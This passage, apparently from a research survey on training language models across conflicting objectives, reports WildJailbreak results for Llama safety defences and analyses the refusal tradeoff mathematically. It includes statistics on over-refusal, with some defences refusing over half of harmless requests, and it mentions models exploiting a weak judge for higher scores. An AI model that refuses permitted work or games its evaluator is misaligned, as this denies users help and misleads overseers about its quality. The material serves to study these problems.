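| With the anchored penalty | 84.6% | 60.8% |

With the anchored penalty, one model handled all the versions of most requests, which shows that the versions usually don't conflict. The variance penalty caused much less damage in mathematics, where most answers can be checked. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that unreliable scores on open-ended requests drag down the reliable ones, but doesn't prove it.

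If the model scores better on an open-ended version than on the anchor, the anchored penalty pushes the better score down. This is useful when the high score comes from exploiting a weak judge, but harmful when the model really is better on the open-ended version.

### Over-refusal

The clearest conflict is between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones that look similar. Paulus and colleagues measured both on WildJailbreak for several defences applied to Llama models. The last three defences in the table started from Llama 3 and the others from Llama 3.1, but the two models behave similarly on most tests.

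| Model or defence | Complied with harmful requests | Didn't comply with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 58.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 27.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues' main method | 6.4% | 30.1% |
| A variant with a different loss | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 32.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 6.9% | 51.6% |
| Lifelong safety alignment | 0.1% | 88.8% |

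The original model did worse on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but the reverse was true of every defended model. A team that always repaired the worst context would therefore switch to fixing over-refusal after one round of safety training. If it then trained only on harmless requests, it could bring back the original problem and start a cycle of retraining. Including both kinds of request in every round, as Paulus and colleagues do, is a sensible precaution.

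Some of this conflict is avoidable. The variant with a different loss was as safe as the main method but refused fewer harmless requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, the main method produced a model that complied with 8.5% of harmful requests and did not comply with only 5.6% of harmless ones. Paulus and colleagues think this is because Qwen is a better attacker and writes more varied harmless requests that look dangerous, which gives the defender more practice. Models in the pruning study also refused more harmless requests after the change, particularly requests for financial advice.

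The conflict is unavoidable when people with different intentions send the same text. If the model refuses such a prompt with probability $r$, it fails on harmful uses with probability $1-r$ and on harmless uses with probability $r$. With $x=2r-1$, these losses are half of those in the straight-line problem. The lowest possible worst-case failure rate is 50%, and without a penalty that adds curvature, the refusal rate could cycle. If a developer required both failure rates to stay at or below 40%, the multipliers would grow forever.

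The deflections that Paulus and colleagues train for give the model a third option besides refusing and complying. If a partial answer gave harmless users most of what they needed but gave harmful users little help, both failure rates could fall well below 50%.
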